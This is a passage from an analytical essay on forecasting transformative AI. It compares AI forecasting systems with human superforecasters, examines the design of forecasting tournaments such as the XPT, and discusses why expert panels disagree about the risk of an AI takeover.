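Another way to use more effort is to run a model several times and average its answers. A model's output is partly random, so it can give quite different probabilities for the same question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, found that across 1,610 questions, averaging 10 runs was much more accurate than using one run chosen at random.

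An exact identity shows where the improvement comes from. If the forecasts are p₁, p₂ and so on, their average is p̄, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, then:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the average Brier score of the individual forecasts. The second measures how much they differ. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 percentage points from their mean of 70%, so the second term is 0.01, and the combined forecast scores 0.09. If both runs had given 70%, averaging them would not have improved the score.

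More runs of one model therefore help only while they keep giving different answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is better to use extra runs on different models. The researchers work at Mantic, which builds AI forecasters. They tried 101 ways of dividing five runs among five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. The best combination used two runs of a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

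Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it lowered the best possible team score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other. The similarity between leading models is a more useful finding than the exact margins, which deserve little weight because Aitchison and colleagues picked the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it.

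*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a more dramatic estimate, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster. But these were older models without access to search, and the measure exaggerates how alike they were, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. If two people who know nothing independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but people would probably also look much more alike on this measure.

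Models differ enough for some combinations to work well. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest one. They found such a pair in 11 of the 16, using weights estimated from earlier questions. Adding more models did not consistently help. Similarly, in FutureEval in spring 2026, teams of two to ten of the best bots did better than the top bot alone, but larger teams became less accurate as weaker bots joined.

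*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the success of business ventures in which combining forecasters rarely beat the single best one and often did worse. The forecasters differed widely in ability, which makes averaging less attractive. But the comparison is with the forecaster who turned out to be best, and nobody knew in advance which one that would be.

The benefit of discussion between models also seems to depend on variety. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, deliberation made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of identical ones. Giving each agent its own share of the evidence also led to more substantial revisions than giving all of them the same material. In a small example from FutureSim, three copies of one model could see their combined forecast, and their predictions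 moved closer together even though they were told in the prompt that their scores would reward distinct information. They were about as accurate as when they worked separately.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

If AI forecasters were much worse than skilled people, their cheap effort would be of little use to the funder. Until the middle of 2025 they clearly were worse. FutureEval compares a team of the ten best bots with ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their excellent records and clear explanations. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every tournament with a Pro team:

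| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Approximate shortfall in probability on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot individually, down from nine of ten in the spring. The choice of which bots to include mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a simple average of every available bot would have fallen well behind the Pros.

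Results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, support the same conclusion. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places on August 20. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems.

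The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, but the institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

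Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had made them largely alone and updated them little, and the AI systems had improved for two years since. The institute had already acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also argued that many of the questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are unlike the unprecedented problems that decision-makers bring to forecasters.

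A more damaging objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and one older model's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

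On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. A system that does well by starting from a good market forecast may do much worse without one, and nobody can supply an equally well-tested price for a question about TAI in the 2040s.

FutureEval avoids several of these problems. The Pros and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had always led by a large margin, but that is no longer true after the two tournaments of 2026. However, the questions resolve within months, so near-parity on them doesn't establish that bots can forecast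 the date of TAI about as well as the Pros.

### When effort becomes cheap

Scott Alexander tried one of these systems, made by FutureSearch, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). It was asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system assigned parts of the research to three subagents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. If the funder's 1,000 hours of human forecasting cost $200 an hour, the same money would buy 25,000 forecasts like this one.

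At that price, a funder could buy far more forecasts than any human panel could provide, each based on more reading than most people would do. This largely removes the need to choose between number and depth on short-term questions. But the forecasts would still share errors, and the experiments on combining models suggest that most of the benefit of averaging comes from a few good but different forecasters. After a few runs of one model, the funder would do better to try another model, or give the same one different evidence, than to buy more runs.

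Alexander also put the question to Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three forecasts may put too much weight on the long failure to develop a vaccine for the common cold.

Alexander was less willing to accept the two systems' forecasts about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. The systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, argued that the question was probably outside the range where the systems are good, but admitted that setting their forecasts aside was "a bad look". Alexander's reason is fair, since the systems' record consists mostly of short-term questions. But people could dismiss any unwelcome forecast about TAI in the same way, and having the systems read hundreds more sources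 wouldn't answer the objection.

A five-minute search through 212 sources resembles a thorough review of existing work, but a researcher who spends months on TAI may produce new analysis, for example by building a model or discovering that a widely used assumption is wrong. AI agents may be able to do this too, at a higher price, but ForecastBench and FutureEval don't measure it.

People could instead use AI models as assistants, which can show them evidence they had missed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and the survey of forecasting agents describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people more accurate even when its instructions made it overconfident. But averaging finished forecasts just moves the better one towards the worse one. In the venture tournament, the best person's forecasts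 combined with the best model's were less accurate than the model's alone.

If every member of a panel consults the same assistant, though, their errors may become more alike. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but most of this was movement towards the true outcome, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and AI tools have improved greatly since then. A funder could guard against shared errors by collecting each person's first forecast before they consult a model.

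### Randomising the hours

None of these experiments makes the comparison the funder needs, between people randomly assigned different numbers of hours on AI questions that will take years to resolve. A simple version would take 1,000 hours in total, with 50 forecasters and 50 questions about AI over the next two or three years. Each person would answer two questions, spending one hour on one and 19 hours on the other, and a second person would answer the same pair with the hours reversed. Every forecaster and every question would then appear once at each level of effort, so neither ability nor difficulty could explain a difference in accuracy.

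A test with 50 questions is probably too small. If the difference in Brier score between the short and long forecasts on a question typically varies by about 0.15, the average difference over 50 questions would have a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction. The gain from the Good Judgment Project's training, at most about 0.02 if the untrained score was 0.20, is smaller than that margin. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take roughly 860 questions and 17,000 hours, and it would be hard to write 860 questions about AI whose outcomes don't depend on the same few developments.

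A trial with AI models would be much cheaper, since researchers could run the same model for five minutes, five hours or several days on each question. They would still need enough separate questions and have to wait for the outcomes. They would also have to save the original model's forecasts, because newer models would probably have replaced it by the time the questions resolved.

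## What happens when each forecaster has many questions to answer?

An organiser with 50 hours of a forecaster's time can ask for 10 forecasts at five hours each or 100 at half an hour each. The longer list makes it much easier to find out who is good. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is truly 0.04 better than another's on average, and the gap on a single question typically varies by 0.2 around that average. After 10 questions, the margin of error on the average gap is about 0.12, so luck could easily put the worse forecaster ahead. After 100 questions, the margin is about 0.04, and the difference is barely detectable. But the organiser would then only know who is better at half-hour forecasts, and would have no five-hour forecasts to use.

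A long list of questions also helps only if enough of them resolve. About three years after the XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, too few to show a significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

### The XPT's long list

Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT as a superforecaster, counted 59 questions, while the institute counts 172. The institute most likely counts each date separately. For example, the question about whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists had three dates (2030, 2050 and 2100). If every question had three dates, 59 questions would count as 177, which is close to the institute's total.

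In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that everyone had to answer the main questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants could answer more, and some answered all of them. McCluskey recalls that the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at others.

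Karger put the commitment at about 50 hours. Divided evenly, that is 51 minutes for each of 59 questions, or 17 minutes for each of 172 forecasts. In that time, participants had to read the background material, make a forecast, explain it, argue with teammates and revise their answers.

McCluskey thought this spread the persuasion too thinly. He would rather have concentrated on a few points that drove the disagreement about AI, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability, even though that meant ignoring most of the list. He also thought the discussion went on too long, with little gained after the first couple of weeks of a persuasion phase that lasted nearly three months. The two complaints are compatible, because extra weeks don't help much if people keep moving between topics without spending long on any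 one disagreement.

Karger largely agrees. The institute could not study whether people's answers to the shorter-run questions converged, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the same question. Karger called this "a flaw of this project" and now leans towards asking fewer questions, expecting better discussion on a single topic or a smaller set of general questions.

Several participants later posted online comments describing low effort. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member had ruled out human extinction unless God decided to end the world. Another lost interest while rewording the same general scepticism for question after question, and dropped out. A biology expert had little to add on AI and went along with everyone else's forecasts. Such deference seems a predictable result of asking specialists about four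 or five subjects. It adds forecasts but no information, and makes the group look more certain than it is.

We can't tell from anonymous comments how common any of this was, and people with a grievance may be more likely to post. But Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, also saw their quality vary widely, from excellent exchanges to some that resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one typical unproductive exchange, an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

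Karger fairly points out that critics can always say participants should have spent longer. Karger also says the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. The institute then ran an eight-week follow-up on AI alone, with 22 people. The median participant spent 80 hours on it in the group sceptical of AI risk and 30 hours in the group worried about it, yet the two groups' views converged very little. A shorter list of topics therefore doesn't reliably produce agreement. It may still produce better forecasts, but the follow-up couldn't test this because its main questions concern the rest of the century.

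### How few people answered each question

The XPT had about 170 participants, but far fewer answered some of its questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, depending on the date, along with 12 to 15 experts. Only five of those experts specialised in AI.

The random selection explains much of this. If each person took 15 of the 45 shorter-run questions, each question would go to a third of the participants, or about 27 of the 80 superforecasters and 11 of the 32 AI experts. Many experts also dropped out before the end.

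The five AI experts' median probability for 2050 was 46%, which is just the third-highest answer. Even if the five were a random sample of AI experts, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all their answers fell on the same side of the wider group's median, leaving it outside the range from their lowest answer to their highest.

A question about economic growth shows how much this can matter. Participants gave the probability that, in some year by 2100, world economic output would be more than 15% above its previous peak. In the tournament, the median was 25% among five AI experts and 2.75% among 34 superforecasters. Karger described this as one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. After the tournament, the institute surveyed more of the participants on the same question. The median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among 78 superforecasters, so the ratio between the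 two groups' medians fell from about nine to less than two.

The survey isn't clearly the better measurement, because it offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion. The five people in the tournament may have thought harder than the 23 who answered later. The change could also reflect who happened to answer. Either way, quoting the 25% as the view of AI experts means relying on the answers of five people.

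### Scores that reward volume

On Metaculus, forecasters choose their own workload, and the scoring system influences the choice. To climb the leaderboard, Lifland spent several months predicting every question due to resolve within a year and a half and updating those forecasts. He later decided that the time would have been better spent on a few important questions.

Under the old points total, Lifland's strategy made sense. Suppose ten minutes' work on a question earns 10 points on average and ten hours' work earns 20. In ten hours, someone could earn 600 points from 60 quick forecasts, or 20 points from one careful one. The careful forecast earns twice as many points as a quick one, but it would have to earn 60 times as many to match the 60 quick forecasts.

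The newer ranking narrows the gap by using average scores, with a zero for each question a forecaster falls short of 40. In the same example, a quick forecaster who answers 40 questions averages 10 points. A careful one who answers ten earns 200 points in total, but the 30 zeros reduce the average to 5. The careful forecaster needs 20 questions, or 200 hours of work, to match the quick one, who spends less than seven hours. This is a big improvement on the old total, and Metaculus has a good reason for the zeros, since a few lucky forecasts could otherwise put someone at the top. But the ranking still gives little reward to a person who wants to spend a year on one question about TAI. No formula based on outcomes can do much for that person, because a question about 2050 won't affect anyone's score for decades.

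Lifland also noticed that competition discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, because when he posted his, the crowd moved towards his forecast and his advantage shrank. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, who at first left few comments. The organisers then required three comments from each person, but most were brief and uninformative.

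Points can also tempt people to copy the crowd. Dillon's analysis for Rethink Priorities found two signs that few did so. The spread of forecasts stayed steady, and the median kept moving, by an average of 9.4 percentage points as a question went from 4 forecasters to 8 and by 7.4 points from 16 to 32. If later forecasters had mostly been copying, the median should have settled. However, people can be hasty without copying anyone, and sixty independent ten-minute guesses would easily pass Dillon's test. Copying could also be more common on the distant questions that Dillon left out, where people have less information.

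### Answers that contradict each other

An organiser can look for hasty answers without waiting for outcomes, by checking whether a person's forecasts obey the rules of probability. For example, AGI can't be more likely to exist by 2030 than by 2050. One XPT participant reported seeing forecasters make this mistake. The same participant remembered someone giving a number below 100 when asked how many humans would ever live in the future.

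Large surveys produce contradictions too. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. The median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later. The respondents also gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI than from AI advances of any kind, which include losing control.

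Critics take these results as a sign that the researchers weren't thinking carefully. That is plausible for a long survey of busy people, but there are other explanations. If different people answered the two versions of a question, the medians can conflict even if nobody contradicted themselves. The wording may also lead careful people to imagine different things. "Every task" brings to mind a list of skills that a machine could master one by one, while "full automation of labour" suggests a world without workers, which makes people think of unions, regulators and customers who prefer a human. Someone could think hard about both questions and not notice that, on the survey's definitions, the first implies the second.

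The XPT's closing survey contains a contradiction from people who had spent months on these subjects. One question asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the institute defined as world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. Another was the growth question described above, which has the same threshold but allows until 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, but the medians that Hadshar reports go the other way:

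| Group | People | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 23 | 15% | 5% |

A difference in who answered probably doesn't explain this, since both questions had the same number of respondents. At least 12 of the 23 AI experts gave 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 of 23 gave 5% or less for 2100. If the same 23 people answered both questions, at least one must have given both answers, and many more could have.

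The label "transformative AI" probably caused part of the problem. People who read it think about how fast AI is improving, whereas people who read about 15% growth may think about economic history, which has no example of such growth. Haste could also have contributed, because this was an unrewarded survey at the end of a long tournament. But wording seems to have affected these respondents more than 30 extra years did, even though they were not casual members of the public.

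Some forecasts seem to contradict each other only because the questions define a term differently. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in the later survey they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation. Bostrom could reasonably affirm AGI well before that definition was met, so a forecaster could consistently give both answers. An automatic check that treated every use of "AGI" as the same event would wrongly mark that forecaster as careless.

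The largest effect came from changing how people saw small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. Their estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The examples changed along with the answer format, so the drop can't be attributed only to asking for odds instead of percentages, as some commentators have done.

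A 750,000-fold drop suggests that many of these people had no specific number in mind. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", and an average of such answers mostly reflects the researchers' choice of examples. By 2024, the institute had not tried this test on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to small probabilities. But the XPT's disagreement about extinction was only about tenfold, so even a much weaker effect could matter.

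Examples can also improve an answer. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and her first guess was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed it to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was roughly 1 in 50,000. Researchers can see which examples help with the sting question because they know the true figure, but they can't do this for human extinction.

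A contradiction is therefore a better reason to ask someone to review their forecast than to discard it. Consistency proves little as well, since anyone who copies the group's median for every date will be consistent. An organiser could separate the effects of haste and wording by randomly assigning people to short or long lists that contain the same pairs of questions. If contradictions are rarer on the short lists, haste was causing some of them. If they disappear only when both versions of a question appear on the same page, the wording is the more likely cause.

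### Ways to reduce the load

LEAP, the institute's newer panel, spreads its questions over monthly surveys. This should reduce fatigue, and it lets the organisers replace questions that events have made obsolete. But it doesn't necessarily give people more time per question. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, which is 11 minutes per question if the survey has only four questions. Monthly surveys may also suit experts better than a long tournament. After the XPT, the institute planned its study of nuclear risk as a single survey of about 100 experts, with perhaps another later, instead of four months of online debate.

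Giving each person a random selection of questions reduces the load further, and works well when the group is large. If each person answers 15 of 45 questions, 1,000 people would produce over 300 answers per question, but 32 AI experts would produce 11 at best. The organisers could avoid this shortage by giving every AI expert all the AI questions and none of the questions about pathogens. Random selection also makes individuals harder to compare, because one person's 15 questions may be easier than another's, and it leaves fewer people able to argue about the same question.

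Asking fewer questions and requiring a written rationale for each is the only one of these remedies that aims directly at depth. Experience on Metaculus suggests that forecasters who are merely required to give a rationale will write a few sentences to comply. With the XPT's prizes for good arguments, participants wrote more than five million words, though the quality varied as much as the debates did. It might work better to ask a small number of questions, have a moderator find out where two people disagree, and pay for time spent on that point. Karger thinks more structure of this kind would have helped the XPT.

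A panel that answers only five questions provides almost no evidence about who is accurate, especially if all five concern the 2040s. A funder can avoid much of this problem by measuring skill elsewhere. Metaculus and similar platforms already have forecasters with records on hundreds of resolved questions, so the panel doesn't need to spend its own hours building them. If the 50 panellists have 20 hours each, they can each answer four questions about TAI at five hours per question.

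## Why do panels of skilled forecasters disagree about AI?

A funder's choice of whom to invite can greatly change a panel's answer. In 2022, three groups with good credentials estimated how likely AI was to lead to disaster by 2100, and the highest estimate was more than 60 times the lowest. In this table, the two XPT medians come from Hadshar, and the third figure is Samotsvety's own aggregate.

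| Panel | Outcome by 2100 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 88 XPT superforecasters | AI causes human extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 0.38% |
| 29 XPT AI experts | The same | 3% |
| 11 members of Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over | 25% |

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### How much of the gap is disagreement?

An AI system could take control of the world and leave most people alive, so a forecaster could reasonably give takeover a 10% chance and extinction 1%. The XPT also asked about an outcome less extreme than extinction, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% by 2100, and the AI experts' was 12%. On this measure, the experts are within about a factor of two of Samotsvety, and the superforecasters within a factor of 12. The comparison is still rough, because AI could take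 over without killing anybody, or kill many people without taking over.

Samotsvety's forecast also assumes that no catastrophe happens before AI systems can plan and act strategically, but this makes little difference. XPT superforecasters gave a 9% chance to a catastrophe of any kind killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. If Samotsvety's members agreed, dropping the assumption would lower their forecast from 25% to no less than about 23%.

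The aggregation formulas also differ, since the XPT figures are medians and Samotsvety's is a geometric mean of odds. But no way of averaging Samotsvety's eleven forecasts would close the gap, because they ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and even the lowest was about eight times the XPT superforecasters' median.

A survey after the XPT allows a closer comparison, because it asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and used almost the same definition of AGI as the FTX Foundation's questions to Samotsvety. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while 23 AI experts gave 6% and 7%. Under the same assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no deadline. That outcome is broader than extinction because it includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but the difference in wording probably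 doesn't explain the whole gap between 3% and 38%.

The two groups disagree mostly about what AGI would do after it arrived. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance within 20 years, by 2042, and 73% by 2100, so its figure for 2070 would probably have been a little over 50%, about four times the superforecasters' figure. But Samotsvety thought disaster was 13 to 38 times as likely as the superforecasters did if AGI arrived, depending on which of the superforecasters' deadlines is used.

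### How people came to be on each panel

The institute looked for XPT experts by contacting universities, AI laboratories and existential-risk organisations, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the institute offered places to those with the most expertise. Of the 80 it chose, 32 were AI experts.

The recruitment reached many people who already took the subject seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These percentages cover all the experts, including specialists in pathogens and nuclear weapons, so the figures for the AI experts alone may be higher or lower.

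Recruitment of this kind can move a median a long way. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 10% and the other 70% put it at 0.5%. A large random sample would have a median of 0.5%. If the more worried researchers were three times as likely to join as the others, they would make up 56% of the panel and the median would rise to 10%. Real opinions are more spread out, so the effect would be less abrupt.

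Spending months on a forecasting tournament is a familiar hobby for a superforecaster but an odd commitment for a professor with a laboratory to run. The experts who agreed to take part in the XPT may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, and most people in 2022 found the idea of AI causing human extinction strange. This is a guess, because nobody measured that openness in the XPT.

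About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The extinction medians still include 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 of the 32 AI experts, so the institute must have kept the forecasts of most people who left early, and dropout affected the debate more than it affected the headline numbers.

The institute's median estimates of extinction risk from AI would have been lower if it had counted only people who answered the survey after the tournament. Hadshar reports medians for this group of 0.225% among superforecasters and 2% among AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for all participants. Both medians are at least a third lower, so the relative gap between superforecasters and experts hardly changes. Only 21 AI experts answered the survey, so the drop from 3% to 2% could easily be chance.

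The superforecasters were selected differently. The Good Judgment Project identified them solely by their rank at the end of a forecasting season (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. That is a good test of skill on events a few months away, but it may also favour people who expect the world to stay much as it is, since most dramatic changes that could happen in a given nine months don't. That expectation would improve a forecaster's score in nearly every season and could still be badly wrong about AI.

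Samotsvety's members also have strong records, and a few are superforecasters, so a difference in short-term forecasting skill probably doesn't explain the gap. The group's ties to effective altruism are a more plausible explanation. To check this, Lifland calculated a separate aggregate for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety. Their forecast for an AI takeover was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group.

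On the log-odds scale, that drop covers only about a sixth of the distance between Samotsvety's 25% and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. The 14% is also fragile, because it comes from five people, or three if Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts as usual. These five were not strictly outsiders either, since they had joined a group whose members discussed AI risk together, and several had since become more involved in effective altruism.

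The same five people gave a slightly higher probability than the whole group to TAI arriving by 2100 (86% compared with 81%), but a lower one to AGI within 20 years (26% compared with 32%). In this tiny sample, involvement in the movement went with greater fear of advanced AI but not with consistently higher confidence that it would arrive by a given date.

### Does joining a movement bias people, or do informed people join?

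Many of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups, but that isn't a reason to discount their forecasts. People who study a risk and conclude that it is serious are more likely to go to meetings about it, take jobs working on it and apply for a tournament about it. If geologists who expected a volcano to erupt were over-represented at a meeting about evacuation, that wouldn't be a reason to doubt their forecast. Attendance would be correlated with high estimates whether those estimates were right or wrong.

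This is a good defence of each expert but a weaker one of the panel's median. People who study the arguments about AI risk and find them unconvincing mostly leave to work on something else. They know as much as those who stayed, at least at first, but recruiters who contact organisations working on existential risk won't find them. The panel's median can therefore be too high even if every expert on it reasoned honestly.

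Superforecasters who never studied the subject don't solve this problem, because they may be sceptical only because they lack information. A funder would learn more from people who were paid to study the topic but did not choose it. Good Judgment ran a similar exercise using Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which most of Samotsvety's members had also read.

### Two groups read Carlsmith's report

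Good Judgment asked superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. They first answered alone, and later could see and challenge each other's views on a shared platform. They last updated their forecasts in May 2023. Their median was 1%, compared with 5% in the original report. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, paid for most of the project.

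Lifland expected similar scepticism when Samotsvety discussed the report. Instead, almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%.

Some people think humanity could lose control to AI without the future being ruined, so they consider disempowerment more likely than existential catastrophe. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. Dividing the superforecasters' 1% for catastrophe by that 40% gives a 2.5% chance of disempowerment. Multiplying their separate answers to the steps of Carlsmith's argument gives about 0.5%. Either way, nearly all of Samotsvety's members thought disempowerment at least twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and perhaps ten times as likely. Whether a world run by AI would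 be a catastrophe is also partly a moral question, as Carlsmith points out, and a good forecasting record is little help in answering it.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that companies would be able to build such systems by 2070 (80% compared with 65%) and that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones (58% compared with 40%). But if the systems did seek power and cause serious damage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that this would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. The XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety disagreed about much the same step.

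In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that the report may push readers towards low estimates by framing the question as how a catastrophe could come about, rather than how humanity would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. If Lifland is right, both groups' estimates may be too low. But the framing doesn't explain why the groups differ, since both read the same one.

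Differences in how the groups discussed the report may partly explain why their forecasts differed. Samotsvety's members discussed it with colleagues they knew, including Lifland, who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 35%. Some members had only skimmed the report or watched a presentation. The superforecasters wrote their first answers alone, so a confident colleague could not sway them at that stage. A funder could test this explanation by randomly assigning readers to discuss a report before or after giving a first forecast.

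Even superforecasters disagree about AGI. Good Judgment's group gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, about three times the 13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave in the survey after the tournament. The definitions may have differed somewhat, and Good Judgment's group could take account of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which appeared after the XPT had ended. Still, anyone who quotes what "superforecasters" think about AGI could choose either figure.

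### Does longer discussion bring agreement?

Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and was not much persuaded by them. The same happened on a larger scale in the XPT, where four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

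Karger and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with participants carefully weighing evidence. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on long-term questions because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones. These people also overestimated other participants' long-term forecasts.

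The extreme long-term forecasts can be explained without assuming bias. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s, and thinks AI will become dangerous only after that, will give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much other people worry is harder to explain this way, and suggests that some of these participants mostly talked to people who agreed with them. Sceptics could be just as prone to confirming their own views, since nobody can soon score their forecasts for 2100 either.

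Some participants blamed the format instead. The experts and superforecasters had already been working for months when they met, and they argued in comment threads, which several found a poor way to explore a complicated disagreement. The institute's eight-week follow-up on AI was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It addressed some of these complaints, for example by including video calls.

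*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project whose organisers chose participants for their opinions. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. The results therefore can't show how common either view is. The selection also partly determined the size of the gap between the groups, but whether that gap closes is informative.

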